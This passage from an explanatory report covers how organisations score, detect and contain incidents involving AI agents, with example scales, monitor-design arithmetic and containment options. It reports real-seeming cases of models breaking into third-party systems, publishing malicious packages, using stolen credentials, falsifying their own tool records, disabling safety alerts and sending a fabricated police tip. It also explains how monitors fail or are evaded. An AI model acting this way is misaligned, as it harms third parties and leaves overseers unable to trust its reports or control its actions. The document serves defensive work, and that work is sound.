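NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to set up severity scoring for incidents and near-misses, but they list severity scores as an area for future work. They name only two factors: the agent's actions and the impact on internal or external systems. The Coalition for Secure AI sorts incidents by severity, "blast radius" (how far the damage spreads), exposure to regulators and effect on customers. Parnes also wants deployers to score their agents' incidents.

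The scale below is illustrative. Its factors are partly borrowed, as the last column shows, but the points and the wording of the grades are invented.

| Factor | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | A person approves some actions | Nobody checks an action before it takes effect | Illustration |
| Access held | Can only read | Can change records in one system | Can move money, or holds keys to several systems | Suggested by workshop findings in ExecutiveGov |
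| Reversibility | Nothing to undo | Staff can undo it with effort | Nobody can undo it fully | The six agencies' May 2026 guidance |
| Reach | The agent's own workspace | Other internal systems | Outside the organisation | NIST, NSA and CISA |
| Agents involved | One | Several | Many, or unknown | Suggested by the Key Practices' advice to investigate similar agents |
| Activity | Confirmed stopped | Probably stopped | Continuing, or unknown | Illustration |

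A total of 0 to 4 is low, 5 to 8 is serious and 9 to 12 is critical. The level should change what people do. For instance, staff might leave a low-level incident for a weekly review but call a senior manager about a critical one, even at night.

A hypothetical company uses an agent to pay supplier invoices. The agent may pay any invoice of up to €5,000 that matches a purchase order, and a clerk handles the rest. Nobody checks the agent's payments in advance, and no attacker is involved in this example.

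- **It attempts a payment.** The agent receives a €4,000 invoice with no purchase order and tries to pay it under an order for something else. The payment software spots the mismatch and refuses. This is a near-miss.
- **It makes a payment.** A week later the agent tries again with another order, and €4,000 goes to the supplier. The clerk notices the next morning, confirms that there was only one such payment and pauses the agent. The supplier agrees to return the money. This is a control incident, although a company could argue about whether one payment is "significant". The false match is a better reason to treat it as one than the sum.
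- **It repeats the payments.** Over a weekend the agent makes 60 mismatched payments, and two other agents built from the same template do likewise. One supplier has gone bankrupt and can't repay. On Monday morning money is still leaving the account.

| Factor | Attempts | Makes | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Access held | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reach | 0 | 2 | 2 |
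| Agents involved | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Activity | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **4 (low)** | **7 (serious)** | **11 (critical)** |

The scores for autonomy and access stay the same throughout because they describe the agent, not the event. The company can fill them in beforehand, so responders only have to score the other four factors during an incident. They should give two points for any factor they don't know and lower the score as facts come in. Repeated near-misses also score higher on this scale. If the software blocked ten payments in one night and the agent was still trying, the total would be 6.

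Adding up points has two weaknesses. An incident with one very bad factor can still have a low total, so a plan might rate any continuing activity outside the organisation as critical, whatever the total. The scale also measures loss of control, not loss of money, so sixty payments of €10 would score the same as sixty of €4,000. A company that already grades incidents by cost should keep doing so and act on whichever grade is higher.

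On this scale, the message board of 27 June would have scored at least 8. Responders would have given two points each for the number of agents, the lack of approval and the continuing activity, and one point each for the agents' access to another internal system and their ability to change files there. This does not test the scale, which was written with hindsight, but none of those points depends on knowing that an attack on Hugging Face would follow.

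The cause does not affect the score. Suppose investigators later find that the invoice for the single €4,000 payment contained hidden text telling the agent which order to use. The event becomes a cybersecurity incident instead of a control incident, but its score is still 7. The company now has to check every other invoice for the same text and find out who planted it.

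## Preparing before anything happens: inventory, access, authority and drills

A company can score an agent's autonomy and access before an incident only if it knows which agents it runs and what they can reach. It needs this inventory in advance because nobody can compile one from scratch in the first hour of an incident.

NIST, NSA and CISA cover preparation in their first two Key Practices, on technical controls and staff readiness. According to National Law Review, the agencies want operators to assume, when designing controls, that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in them. That assumption seems reasonable after the events of July 2026. Most of the advice also works for a company that uses an agent to pay its invoices.

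### Listing the agents and limiting their access

Responders first need a list of every agent. Robert Saul runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers during security incidents. His slides for NIST's May 2026 workshop, *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, warn that AI systems create accounts and keys that never appear in the lists responders use. If someone steals such a key, the customer can't tell what the thief can reach, how to revoke the key, or which part of the business will stop when they do. Saul wants each of these identities to have a human owner, including less obvious ones such as the trust relationship that lets one agent give orders to another.

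Here is an invented entry for the company in the earlier example, whose agent pays supplier invoices of up to €5,000.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of accounts payable, with a named deputy |
| Purpose | Pays about 400 supplier invoices a week |
| Model and harness | Provider, model version, harness version, current instructions |
| Tools | Read the invoice mailbox, look up orders, make payments, email suppliers |
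| Credentials | Separate keys for mailbox, orders and bank, with steps for revoking each |
| Data | Supplier names, bank details, order history |
| Related agents | Two others built from the same template |
| If it stops | A clerk pays urgent invoices by hand; late fees start after three days |

ExecutiveGov reported that participants at the NIST workshop also wanted records of supporting infrastructure and outside suppliers. A company with hundreds of agents will not finish such a list quickly. Saul advises picking one system and starting today.

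The second job is to give each agent its own identity. If three agents share a key, the logs show one account, and revoking the key stops all three. Permissions should be as narrow as the task allows, so the invoice agent can read purchase orders but can't edit them. In TechRadar, Ariel Parnes also recommends short-lived credentials. A key that expires after an hour is less useful to a thief, but short expiry doesn't help if a hijacked agent can request another key.

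The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* gives more detail on the first Key Practice. Operators should restrict network access to an allowlist, a short list of permitted addresses, and route that traffic through a gateway they monitor. Where possible, they should discard each machine after a single task. That would have helped at OpenAI, where the package server outlived each run and so let agents leave messages for one another. Developers should pay particular attention to any way an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unobserved. The agencies also want people and AI systems to attack these controls before operators rely on them, but AI systems should do so only where a stray action couldn't harm a critical system.

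Third, the operator sorts the agent's possible actions by whether anyone can undo them, as the six agencies advised in May. Reading an invoice leaves nothing to undo, and a clerk can correct a wrong ledger entry. The company may recover a payment if the supplier is solvent and honest. An email that reveals one supplier's bank details to another cannot be undone. The company could let the agent read and make ledger entries freely, hold its payments for an hour before release, and require a person to approve any message containing bank details. The hold only helps if a person or a program checks the queue during that hour.

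Sorting actions one at a time can miss dangerous combinations. An agent that can both edit an order and pay invoices against it can make its own payments look legitimate, even though the edit alone is easy to reverse. Payments can also add up, so the company might set a daily limit as well as a limit per invoice.

### Keeping records the agent cannot change

The fourth job is to decide which records to keep. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* lists six kinds:

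- the prompt and the material the agent read
- the tools available to it
- its actions, with the reasoning behind them
- who gave it authority, and through which other agents
- its output and where that output went
- a snapshot of its configuration

Without these, the invoice company would know only that a trusted account had paid €4,000. To explain the payment, an investigator needs the invoice as the agent read it, the order it looked up, its written reasoning and the instructions in force that day. The Key Practices also call for keeping records of rejected actions, such as the blocked payment that was the first warning in the invoice example.

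Saul points out that investigators will not have evidence that nobody collected before the incident, and advises companies to keep logs for at least as long as they usually take to notice a problem. Saul also suggests a reference card that lists each question an investigator might ask, the log that contains the answer, and the search to run.

The agent must not be able to alter these records, so its account should have no permission to edit or delete them. The harness or the network gateway should write them, because an agent may falsify its own report of what it did, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July. The Key Practices call for logs with timestamps and protection against tampering.

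Keeping full records creates legal and storage problems. The invoice agent's prompts contain personal data, which privacy law may require the company to delete, while a lawsuit may require it to keep them. The National Law Review article advises companies to settle these conflicts before an incident. Developers also have to store model weights and checkpoints (saved intermediate versions of a model), and the agencies ask them to keep only what an investigation needs. NIST plans to examine how its logging guidance should change for AI, according to MeriTalk, so for now companies have to choose their own retention periods.

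### Anthropic's four incidents

An unchecked assumption that test machines were offline led to four incidents in 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. All four happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner, Irregular. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the open connection.

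Each model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The table combines the July account with Anthropic's September assessment, which added the fourth incident.

| Model | What it did | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic's preliminary view is that this was no more severe than the others |
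| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, in four runs | It extracted credentials, reached several hundred rows of production data and deleted records |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software | 15 real systems ran it within about an hour; the model used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database |
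| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets when it couldn't reach the fictional one | It broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real |

Each of the seven runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, and nobody intervened. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. It found three incidents the next day and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

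That first search covered 141,006 runs but missed the January incident, which staff found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. It could do this only because it had kept the records. A company that deleted its logs after 90 days would have lost the January evidence before August.

In July, Anthropic listed precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including testing every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs live. Trying to load an outside web page from a test machine would probably have revealed the problem. The instructions also did not specify which systems were in scope, and Anthropic thought specifying this clearly would likely have kept Claude off the internet.

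The September findings make that last claim less convincing. When researchers replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. But Mythos 5 continued despite stronger hints that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of its incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. A line about scope would probably have helped with Opus 4.7 but might have done little for Mythos 5.

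In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it also blamed the models for recklessness and for biased reasoning about whether they were in a simulation. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Operators should test the isolation themselves, because they can't count on the model to detect that it is missing and stop.

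Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards, and refers readers to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) for the details. METR has also agreed to investigate the incidents independently, initially for eight weeks.

### Who may act, and who answers at night

Technical limits will sometimes fail, so someone must have the authority to stop the agent. Saul has seen customers improvise this decision during an incident and do more damage than the attacker, because stopping an agent halfway through a task can corrupt data in other systems. The remedy is to write down the options for each system in advance, along with the harm each would do to the business and the name of the person who may accept that harm. This authority has to be in place before anyone chooses what to shut down.

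The on-call engineer should be able to pause the invoice agent without asking anyone, because a few hours of late payments cost little. Shutting down the whole payment system might need approval from the finance director, or from a deputy if the director is asleep. The company should also promise not to punish anyone for a false alarm, or the engineer may wait too long to pause the agent.

Developers face the same question with higher stakes. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, published by the research organisation RAND in July 2025, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in companies' published safety frameworks. Under the Key Practices, senior leaders should also be satisfied with the risk before a training run, evaluation or deployment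 starts or resumes. One risk assessment may cover several runs, which saves time but repeats any mistake in it, such as wrongly assuming that the test machines are offline.

In-Q-Tel wants every AI system to have a short-term containment plan before deployment. The plan covers what to do with the system while people look for the cause of a failure, which can take weeks (Brennen, 2026, *AI Incident Response Guidebook*). Brennen also wants a written policy on when to watch a misbehaving system and when to interrupt it. Watching may reveal more about the cause, but it is hard to justify when an agent is moving money.

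Responders who have permission to act still need to be alerted in time. The training organisation SANS published lessons from a debrief by the company attacked in July 2026, which it does not name but which is clearly Hugging Face. The company's systems raised alerts, but at the wrong severity and over a weekend, so no one on call was paged. SANS suggests that security teams ask whether anyone would be paged within an hour if a slow attack started at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, how long it would take to replace every credential, and when they last actually did so. SANS sells courses on these skills, but a company can answer the questions without buying one.

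The plan should also include the telephone number of a security contact at the deployer's model provider who is available at weekends, and list which account details that person will ask for. The Key Practices recommend a channel for outside reports, since someone outside the company may be the first to see an agent misbehave. A published email address is enough if someone reads it at weekends and can reach the person with authority to stop the agent.

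Organisations that run no agents also need to prepare. SANS asks whether a company's plan covers a breach caused by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call, what evidence to request and what the company owes its own customers.

### Contracts and a spare model

Some of the evidence and authority will sit with other companies, so preparation includes contracts. The lawyers in National Law Review single out terms on notice, cooperation, confidentiality and indemnity (who pays for the damage). In practice, a deployer wants to know:

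- how many hours the provider has to report an incident that affects it
- which logs the provider keeps, for how long, and how quickly it will hand them over
- whether the deployer may show those logs to other victims or to the government
- who will join an investigation outside office hours

A small customer may be unable to change a large provider's standard terms, but it can read them beforehand and keep its own copies of whatever the provider won't promise to keep. SC Media also recommends choosing agent platforms that can send their logs to the monitoring tools a company already uses. Developers and outside evaluators also need a clause naming who checks that a test environment is offline and who confirms the result.

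A deployer may also need a second AI model that it can run itself, as Hugging Face did when commercial models refused its requests in July. Security leaders in the debrief raised the question of whether to keep such a model ready more often than any other subject, according to SANS. Arranging the computing power can take weeks, so SANS advises approving it in advance. It recommends that most organisations rent capacity instead of buying chips, and use a simple harness that works with any model.

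Renting may avoid the refusals, but it sends the evidence, which may include stolen passwords, to another company's machines. An organisation with very sensitive data may have good reason to pay for its own hardware. In either case, staff should test the model on real attack code beforehand and check it for hidden behaviour, which the company in the debrief admitted it had not yet done.

### Running a tabletop exercise

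In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator reveals an imaginary incident in stages, and staff talk through it without touching any live system. The following example is a one-hour script for the invoice company.

| Minute | The facilitator announces | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Saturday, 02:10. The payment software has flagged 14 payments against the wrong orders since midnight. | Nobody knows whether this alert would wake anyone. |
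| 8 | 02:40. An engineer sees a new payment every two minutes. The finance director isn't answering the phone. | The group argues about whether the engineer may stop the agent. |
| 18 | 03:05. The engineer has paused the agent, but payments continue. | People try to remember which other agents exist. |
| 28 | 09:00. A supplier emails the sales address. Someone using the company's account has changed records in the supplier's system. | The email would wait until Monday, or the group treats it as unrelated. |
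| 38 | 11:00. The model provider's help desk promises a reply in two working days. | Nobody has another number, and someone goes to look for the contract. |
| 46 | 14:00. Investigators ask what the agent read before the first bad payment. | The logs don't contain it, or the agent could have edited them. |
| 54 | Sunday, 17:00. All three agents are off. Finance wants them back by morning. | The group agrees because everything is quiet. |

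The engineer who would be on call should take part in the drill, along with the agent's owner, a lawyer and someone who handles the press. Saul wants both the engineers who build the AI system and the managers who depend on it to attend. Participants should use only the documents they could open at the hour of the simulated incident. One person should record how long each decision takes, especially the decision to stop the agent, and someone should call the phone numbers in the plan to check who answers.

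If the group gets through without trouble, the scenario was probably too easy. Every failure needs an owner and a date for fixing it, and the group should then repeat the part that went wrong. SANS suggests a harder version with two or more serious incidents in the same week. A discussion can't prove that the pause button works, so engineers need to test it separately by stopping a real agent and revoking its keys at a quiet time.

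In-Q-Tel runs a 60-minute role-play of this kind. In one scenario, a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detector that officials are using to judge a video with serious geopolitical consequences. The scenario has no attacker, which fits In-Q-Tel's analysis of 169 AI incidents that the media reported between 1988 and 2021. Brennen puts the share of incidents that were unintentional at 95%. That figure predates today's agents and covers only failures that reached the press.

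CISA's exercises were larger and had a different aim. The first, in June 2024, brought more than 50 experts from governments and companies to a Microsoft office in Virginia for four hours. CISA listed OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia among the participants. They worked through a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system and looked for ways to share information and improve their response plans (SecurityWeek, *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*). CISA kept the scenario secret, as is usual, but an official told Axios that it reflected current threats (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models, hosted the second exercise in San Francisco, with more than 90 experts.

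CISA planned to turn the lessons of the first exercise into a playbook and test it in the second. The exercises gave companies and officials practice working together, but the first one defined an incident by the threat it posed to an AI system and its data. That definition doesn't fit well when an agent attacks third parties but leaves its operator's systems intact, so companies that took part in 2024 still need to rehearse for that case.

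### How ready organisations are

There is little good evidence on how many organisations have made any of these preparations. Brennen states that few are prepared for AI failures but gives no percentage. Galileo's *AI Incident Response* reports that 84.9% of AI teams had an incident in the previous six months and 8.4% had none. These figures come from Galileo's own research and appear without a sample size alongside them. Galileo also sells tools for evaluating AI, so it has a commercial interest in a high figure. The figures measure how many teams had incidents, not how many had a plan for them.

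Craig Porter of the research company Gartner predicted at a 2026 conference that at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions will come from breaches of internal policy or misguided AI behaviour, with malicious attacks causing the rest. TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* also reports his view that companies lack a shared definition of an AI incident. Without one, surveys of their readiness will be hard to compare. A company can learn more about its own readiness by timing its answer to the question about 2 a.m. on a Saturday.

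## Detecting that an agent has gone wrong

The engineer authorised to stop the invoice agent at 2 a.m. first needs an alert. Two of the ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA cover detection. Practice 3 is to monitor for unexpected activity, and Practice 4 is to validate and secure the monitors. An operator can recognise unexpected activity only if it has written down what it expects. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to give their monitor the scope of the exercise. The monitor should alert a person and end any run that goes outside that scope.

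### What each layer records

An agent's action passes through several systems, and each keeps a different record. When the invoice agent pays a supplier, the model writes some reasoning and requests a payment. The harness passes on the request, the host machine (the computer the harness runs on) opens a connection to the bank, the network carries the request, and the bank checks the agent's key.

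| Layer | What a monitor can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | Written reasoning, messages, requests to use tools | Intentions the model doesn't write down; whether an action succeeded |
| Harness | Each tool call, with its inputs and results | What a script does after the agent has started it |
| Host machine | Programs started, files opened or changed | The agent's reasons; actions inside remote services |
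| Network | Addresses contacted, amount of data sent | The contents of encrypted traffic; misuse of a permitted address |
| Accounts | Logins, use of keys, changes to permissions | Harmful actions that the permissions allow |

Written reasoning is usually the best evidence of what an agent is trying to do, but how much it reveals varies by model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves this out. Developers can damage this evidence by accident. Anthropic discovered that a fraction of its training runs had trained a model on its own written reasoning. The company tries to avoid this because it may teach the model to hide its thinking.

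Developers can also monitor a model's internal activity. OpenAI does this with activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in that activity, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. A deployer that rents a model over the internet usually can't see this activity, and may not receive the model's full reasoning either.

The harness is the best place to stop an action, because tool calls pass through it before they take effect. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it finds either, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

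Most companies already have security software for their machines and networks, but Microsoft warns that standard security monitoring doesn't pick up unusual patterns in a model's output or unexpected behaviour after an update. Network monitoring also works badly when an agent misuses a connection it is supposed to have, as OpenAI's agents did with their package server.

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, Parnes (2026) criticises the Key Practices for leaving out the identity layer, meaning the accounts and keys that agents use. The criticism is a little harsh, since the three agencies advise operators to limit each agent's access to what its task requires, and they mention credential management among the established practices they build on. But limiting what a key can access is not the same as monitoring how an agent uses it. The omission matters most to outsiders, who often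 have only their own logs as evidence.

Monitoring accounts means looking for changes in how an agent uses its keys. The invoice agent has only ever used its purchase order key to read orders. If the agent tries to edit an order with that key, or somebody uses the key from an unfamiliar machine, the company should find out at once.

Comparing records from different layers can also expose false entries. For sensitive workloads, OpenAI compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person. This would help detect agents like the ones that falsified their own tool records in July.

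### Canaries

A canary is a planted file or credential that no legitimate task uses. The invoice company could leave a fake bank key in a folder that its agent can open but never needs. The key gives access to nothing, and any attempt to use it raises an alarm. The company doesn't have to define bad behaviour in advance, and it should get few false alarms because nobody has a good reason to use the key.

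Canaries may work better against agents than against people. The SANS Institute points out that a careful human attacker may avoid one, while an agent issuing thousands of commands could trip one within the first hour. The defenders in the July case told SANS that they should have had such traps. The agents that broke into Hugging Face collected credentials for more than two days, so a fake credential might have revealed the intrusion before the weekend was over.

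A fake key that raises an alarm when used is a more reliable canary than a fake file that raises an alarm when opened, because backup software opens files all the time and an agent asked to summarise a folder may innocently read everything in it. The operator should keep its list of canaries where agents can't read it. Canaries can't detect an agent that does harm through its normal work, such as paying €4,000 against the wrong order.

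### Why most alarms are false

Bad sessions are rare, which creates a different problem for monitors that judge behaviour. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and one of them goes wrong. Its monitor catches 95% of bad sessions but also wrongly flags 1% of good ones, or about 100 a day. These figures are illustrative, but the rate of bad sessions is not unrealistic. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of its Mythos Preview model, reports that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 completions. A completion is a single response, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

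The number of false alarms for each true one is:

(share of good sessions × rate of wrong flags) ÷ (share of bad sessions × rate of catches)

= (0.9999 × 0.01) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.95) ≈ 105

The monitor raises about 100 false alarms and roughly one true alarm a day, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real, even though it sounds very accurate. Raising its catch rate to 100% would only reduce the number of false alarms per true alarm from 105 to 100. Halving the false alarm rate would halve that number.

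A second monitor that examines only the flagged sessions can reduce the false alarms much further. For example, it might confirm 90% of the bad sessions and wrongly confirm 5% of the good ones.

| | First monitor alone | With a second check |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms a day | 100 | 5 |
| False alarms for each true one | 105 | 6 |
| Staff time at 10 minutes an alarm | 17 hours a day | 1 hour a day |
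| Share of bad sessions caught | 95% | 85.5% |
| Bad sessions missed in a year | 18 | 53 |

The company now needs one hour of staff time a day instead of 17, but it misses almost three times as many bad sessions. The second check can't recover anything the first monitor missed, which is a reason to make the first monitor oversensitive, as OpenAI does with its probes. The 5% figure also assumes that the second check has information the first monitor didn't. If both monitors read the same transcript in the same way, they will probably wrongly flag the same innocent sessions.

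OpenAI published the details of its own system on 29 October 2026. If the probes flag a session, an AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. The reviewer passes anything suspicious to an investigating agent, which can read the whole transcript and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. Training runs for the most advanced models and the traffic of OpenAI's internal coding agents skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic's search of its old transcripts also ran in two stages.

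OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the sessions that the probes don't flag, because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unknown kinds of misbehaviour. In the example above, that would add about 495 sessions a day and catch less than one missed case a year. Such a sample is therefore mainly useful for learning what the first monitor misses, and only when traffic is far higher than in the example.

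False alarms are easier for a small deployer to handle. The invoice agent handles about 400 payments a week, so a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of them produces about four false alarms a week, and a clerk can check them all.

False alarms are more disruptive when the monitor blocks actions instead of reporting them. In the example, automatic blocking without a second check would interrupt 100 good sessions a day. An operator might block only a few clear violations, such as internet access in an offline test, and send less clear cases to a reviewer.

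Deployers that rely on their model provider's monitoring may learn of a problem only after the agent has acted. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers, warns that the company's checks run alongside the agent's work and may identify a concern only once an action is complete. Stopping the session doesn't undo that action. OpenAI advises customers not to retry the blocked work automatically, to keep the relevant records and to review what the agent has already changed. Customers can have the alerts sent to their own systems, which is worth setting up in advance, ideally so that the alerts reach whoever is on call.

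### Protecting and testing the monitors

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had interfered with monitoring, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026). Monitors should therefore run under accounts that the agents can't use, and a person should have to approve any change to an alert. A monitor that stops reporting should trigger an alarm, because otherwise a broken monitor looks the same as one that has found no problems.

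Protection also has to start in training. Anthropic adapted its classifier before using it there, so as not to reward models for evading it.

Outsiders can find weaknesses that the operator has overlooked. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research found several. OpenAI says it has since patched them, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

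The simplest failure is a monitor that isn't switched on. OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors for misbehaving models were not active on the evaluations where the July incident began. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live, but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Operators can find such gaps by checking which monitor covers each agent in their inventory.

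An operator can measure a monitor's catch rate by inserting known bad sessions and counting how many lead to an alert that a person reads. Replaying an old incident is an easier test because the operator already knows what to look for. In OpenAI's replay of the July events, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped.

A real case in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the live internet through a flaw in the network's settings for DNS (the system that looks up internet addresses). Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going.

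An earlier version of OpenAI's monitor caught every interaction that employees had reported independently, according to Blockchain News, but it may also have missed interactions that employees did not notice. OpenAI admitted that it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in real traffic, IT Brief UK reported. Operators cannot simply look up a figure like the 95% in the example.

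Detection can also fail when staff review the alarms. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, and it is tightening the criteria for dismissing them. People who have closed 100 false alarms in a day will be tempted to close the next one without much thought, so test cases should go through the reviewers too.

### Cases found late or by outsiders

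On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and nobody at Anthropic noticed for 72 days. The model wrote that it had seen someone matching the description near the street named on the police website.

According to Anthropic's report, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model was making up and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

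Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, during the transcript review it had begun in July, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, and they called the delay unacceptable.

Most of the layers described above would have shown nothing unusual, because the agent's job was to visit websites and it used no stolen key. But the harness handled the form and its invented text, so a rule that held every form sent to an outside website until someone approved it would have stopped the tip. Anthropic has since heavily restricted some of its web tools and moved some evaluations offline.

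The tip did little damage because the police department recognised it as spam and never passed it to investigators. FOX 29's *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website* adds that the department requires a person to review every tip. But because the police dismissed the tip as spam, they had no reason to complain, and the message didn't reveal its sender.

An outsider's review mattered more in the case of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran its hacking exercise from 25 to 28 July. On the last day, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that the team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

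The response to the alert was quick, but one agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). A bystander's public warning and the maintainer's refusal protected the project's users. AISI (2026) reports that it has since done extensive work on its sandboxes and monitoring.

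Both cases support the advice to set up a channel for outside reports, but they also show how little an operator can rely on it. The police didn't know they had anything to report. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed anything either. The people who spotted the malicious code had no obvious reason to contact AISI, which had no connection to the project.

Operators can make themselves easier to find by sending their agents' traffic from network addresses publicly registered in their own name, with a security contact listed. The contact should accept reports from people who don't know whether an AI agent was involved, since many victims will see only a strange login or a suspicious message. A report that gives the time, the network address and a copy of any text would usually be enough to start a search.

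The operator then has to connect the report to a particular run, possibly months later. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recommends that every evaluation leave a "receipt", so that a customer can later check whether its tests used a faulty configuration. The same records would help operators trace outside reports to specific runs. An operator can test the process by having a colleague send a realistic complaint about a known run and timing how long staff take to find the run and call someone who can stop the agent.

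## Containing an agent: what to stop, how fast and who decides

Once an alert looks real, responders have to limit the damage before they know the cause. In Key Practice 6, NIST, NSA and CISA want operators to shut down the affected trajectories automatically, pause similar agents and revoke any credentials the agents accessed, according to National Law Review. Operators should then rebuild compromised environments and close the routes by which an agent could return, such as backdoors in code and hidden communication channels.

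The Vanguard USA lists the events a shutdown policy should cover: unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that stop working or have been tampered with. An operator may therefore have to stop an agent that has done nothing wrong, because nobody can see what it is doing.

### Six ways to stop an agent

The measures below run from narrowest to widest. Sub-agents are agents that another agent has started to do part of its work.

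| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves running | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one action | A single tool call | The agent, which may try another route | Little, unless the action was urgent and legitimate |
| Pause the session | New actions by one agent on one task | Queued jobs, sub-agents, scripts the agent has started | Half-finished work |
| Revoke credentials | Access to services that check the revoked key | The agent, logins that are still open, other keys it holds | Anything else that uses the same key stops too |
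| Cut network access | Contact with other machines | Programs on the machine, jobs in outside services | Staff may lose remote access and live logs |
| Pause all similar agents | Agents with the same model, template or task | Agents missing from the inventory, accounts already planted | Staff must do all the agents' work by hand |
| Shut the service down | The system the agents act through | Effects elsewhere, such as money sent or data copied | Customers lose the service |

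**Blocking** an agent takes little effort, but the agent can quickly find a way round the block. TechTarget's *First fully agentic ransomware attack sparks readiness concerns* reports that an attacking agent went from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds. Sysdig, a security company, investigated the attack and calls it the first ransomware attack that AI carried out from start to finish.

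When the agent is the company's own, the harness can refuse an action and offer a safe alternative. For example, the invoice company's harness could refuse a mismatched payment and tell the agent to send the invoice to the clerk. Check Point, another security company, found that this approach prevented attacks about as well as plain blocking, and that agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did with no safeguards, according to ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*. These were laboratory results from a company that sells security products.

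Pausing an agent often stops less than people expect. In the tabletop exercise, payments continued after the engineer had paused the invoice agent. The bank may already have accepted a batch of payments, one of the two agents built from the same template may be making the payments, or a sub-agent may still be running. Revoking the bank key would stop payments by a sub-agent that uses it, but somebody would have to call the bank to cancel the batch. Agents may also keep notes between sessions. If an attacker's text has got into those notes, the agent may follow it again next time, so the operator should freeze the notes too.

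Operators should pause an agent through its harness or its keys, because a message telling the model to stop doesn't remove its access to tools. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", which checks that a stopped agent is doing nothing and can no longer reach any system. Operators should repeat the drill with teams of agents.

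**Revoking credentials** cuts off an agent's access across services, which is why participants at NIST's workshop wanted containment based on an agent's permissions rather than the machine it runs on, according to ExecutiveGov. Revocation works best when each agent has its own key. An executive at the security company DigiCert suggests dividing agents into small groups and giving each workload an identity that a company can revoke through its cloud provider (IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*). Staff should disable the key on the issuing service's platform, as IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* advises for retired agents. Deleting the agent's copy of the key leaves any other copies working.

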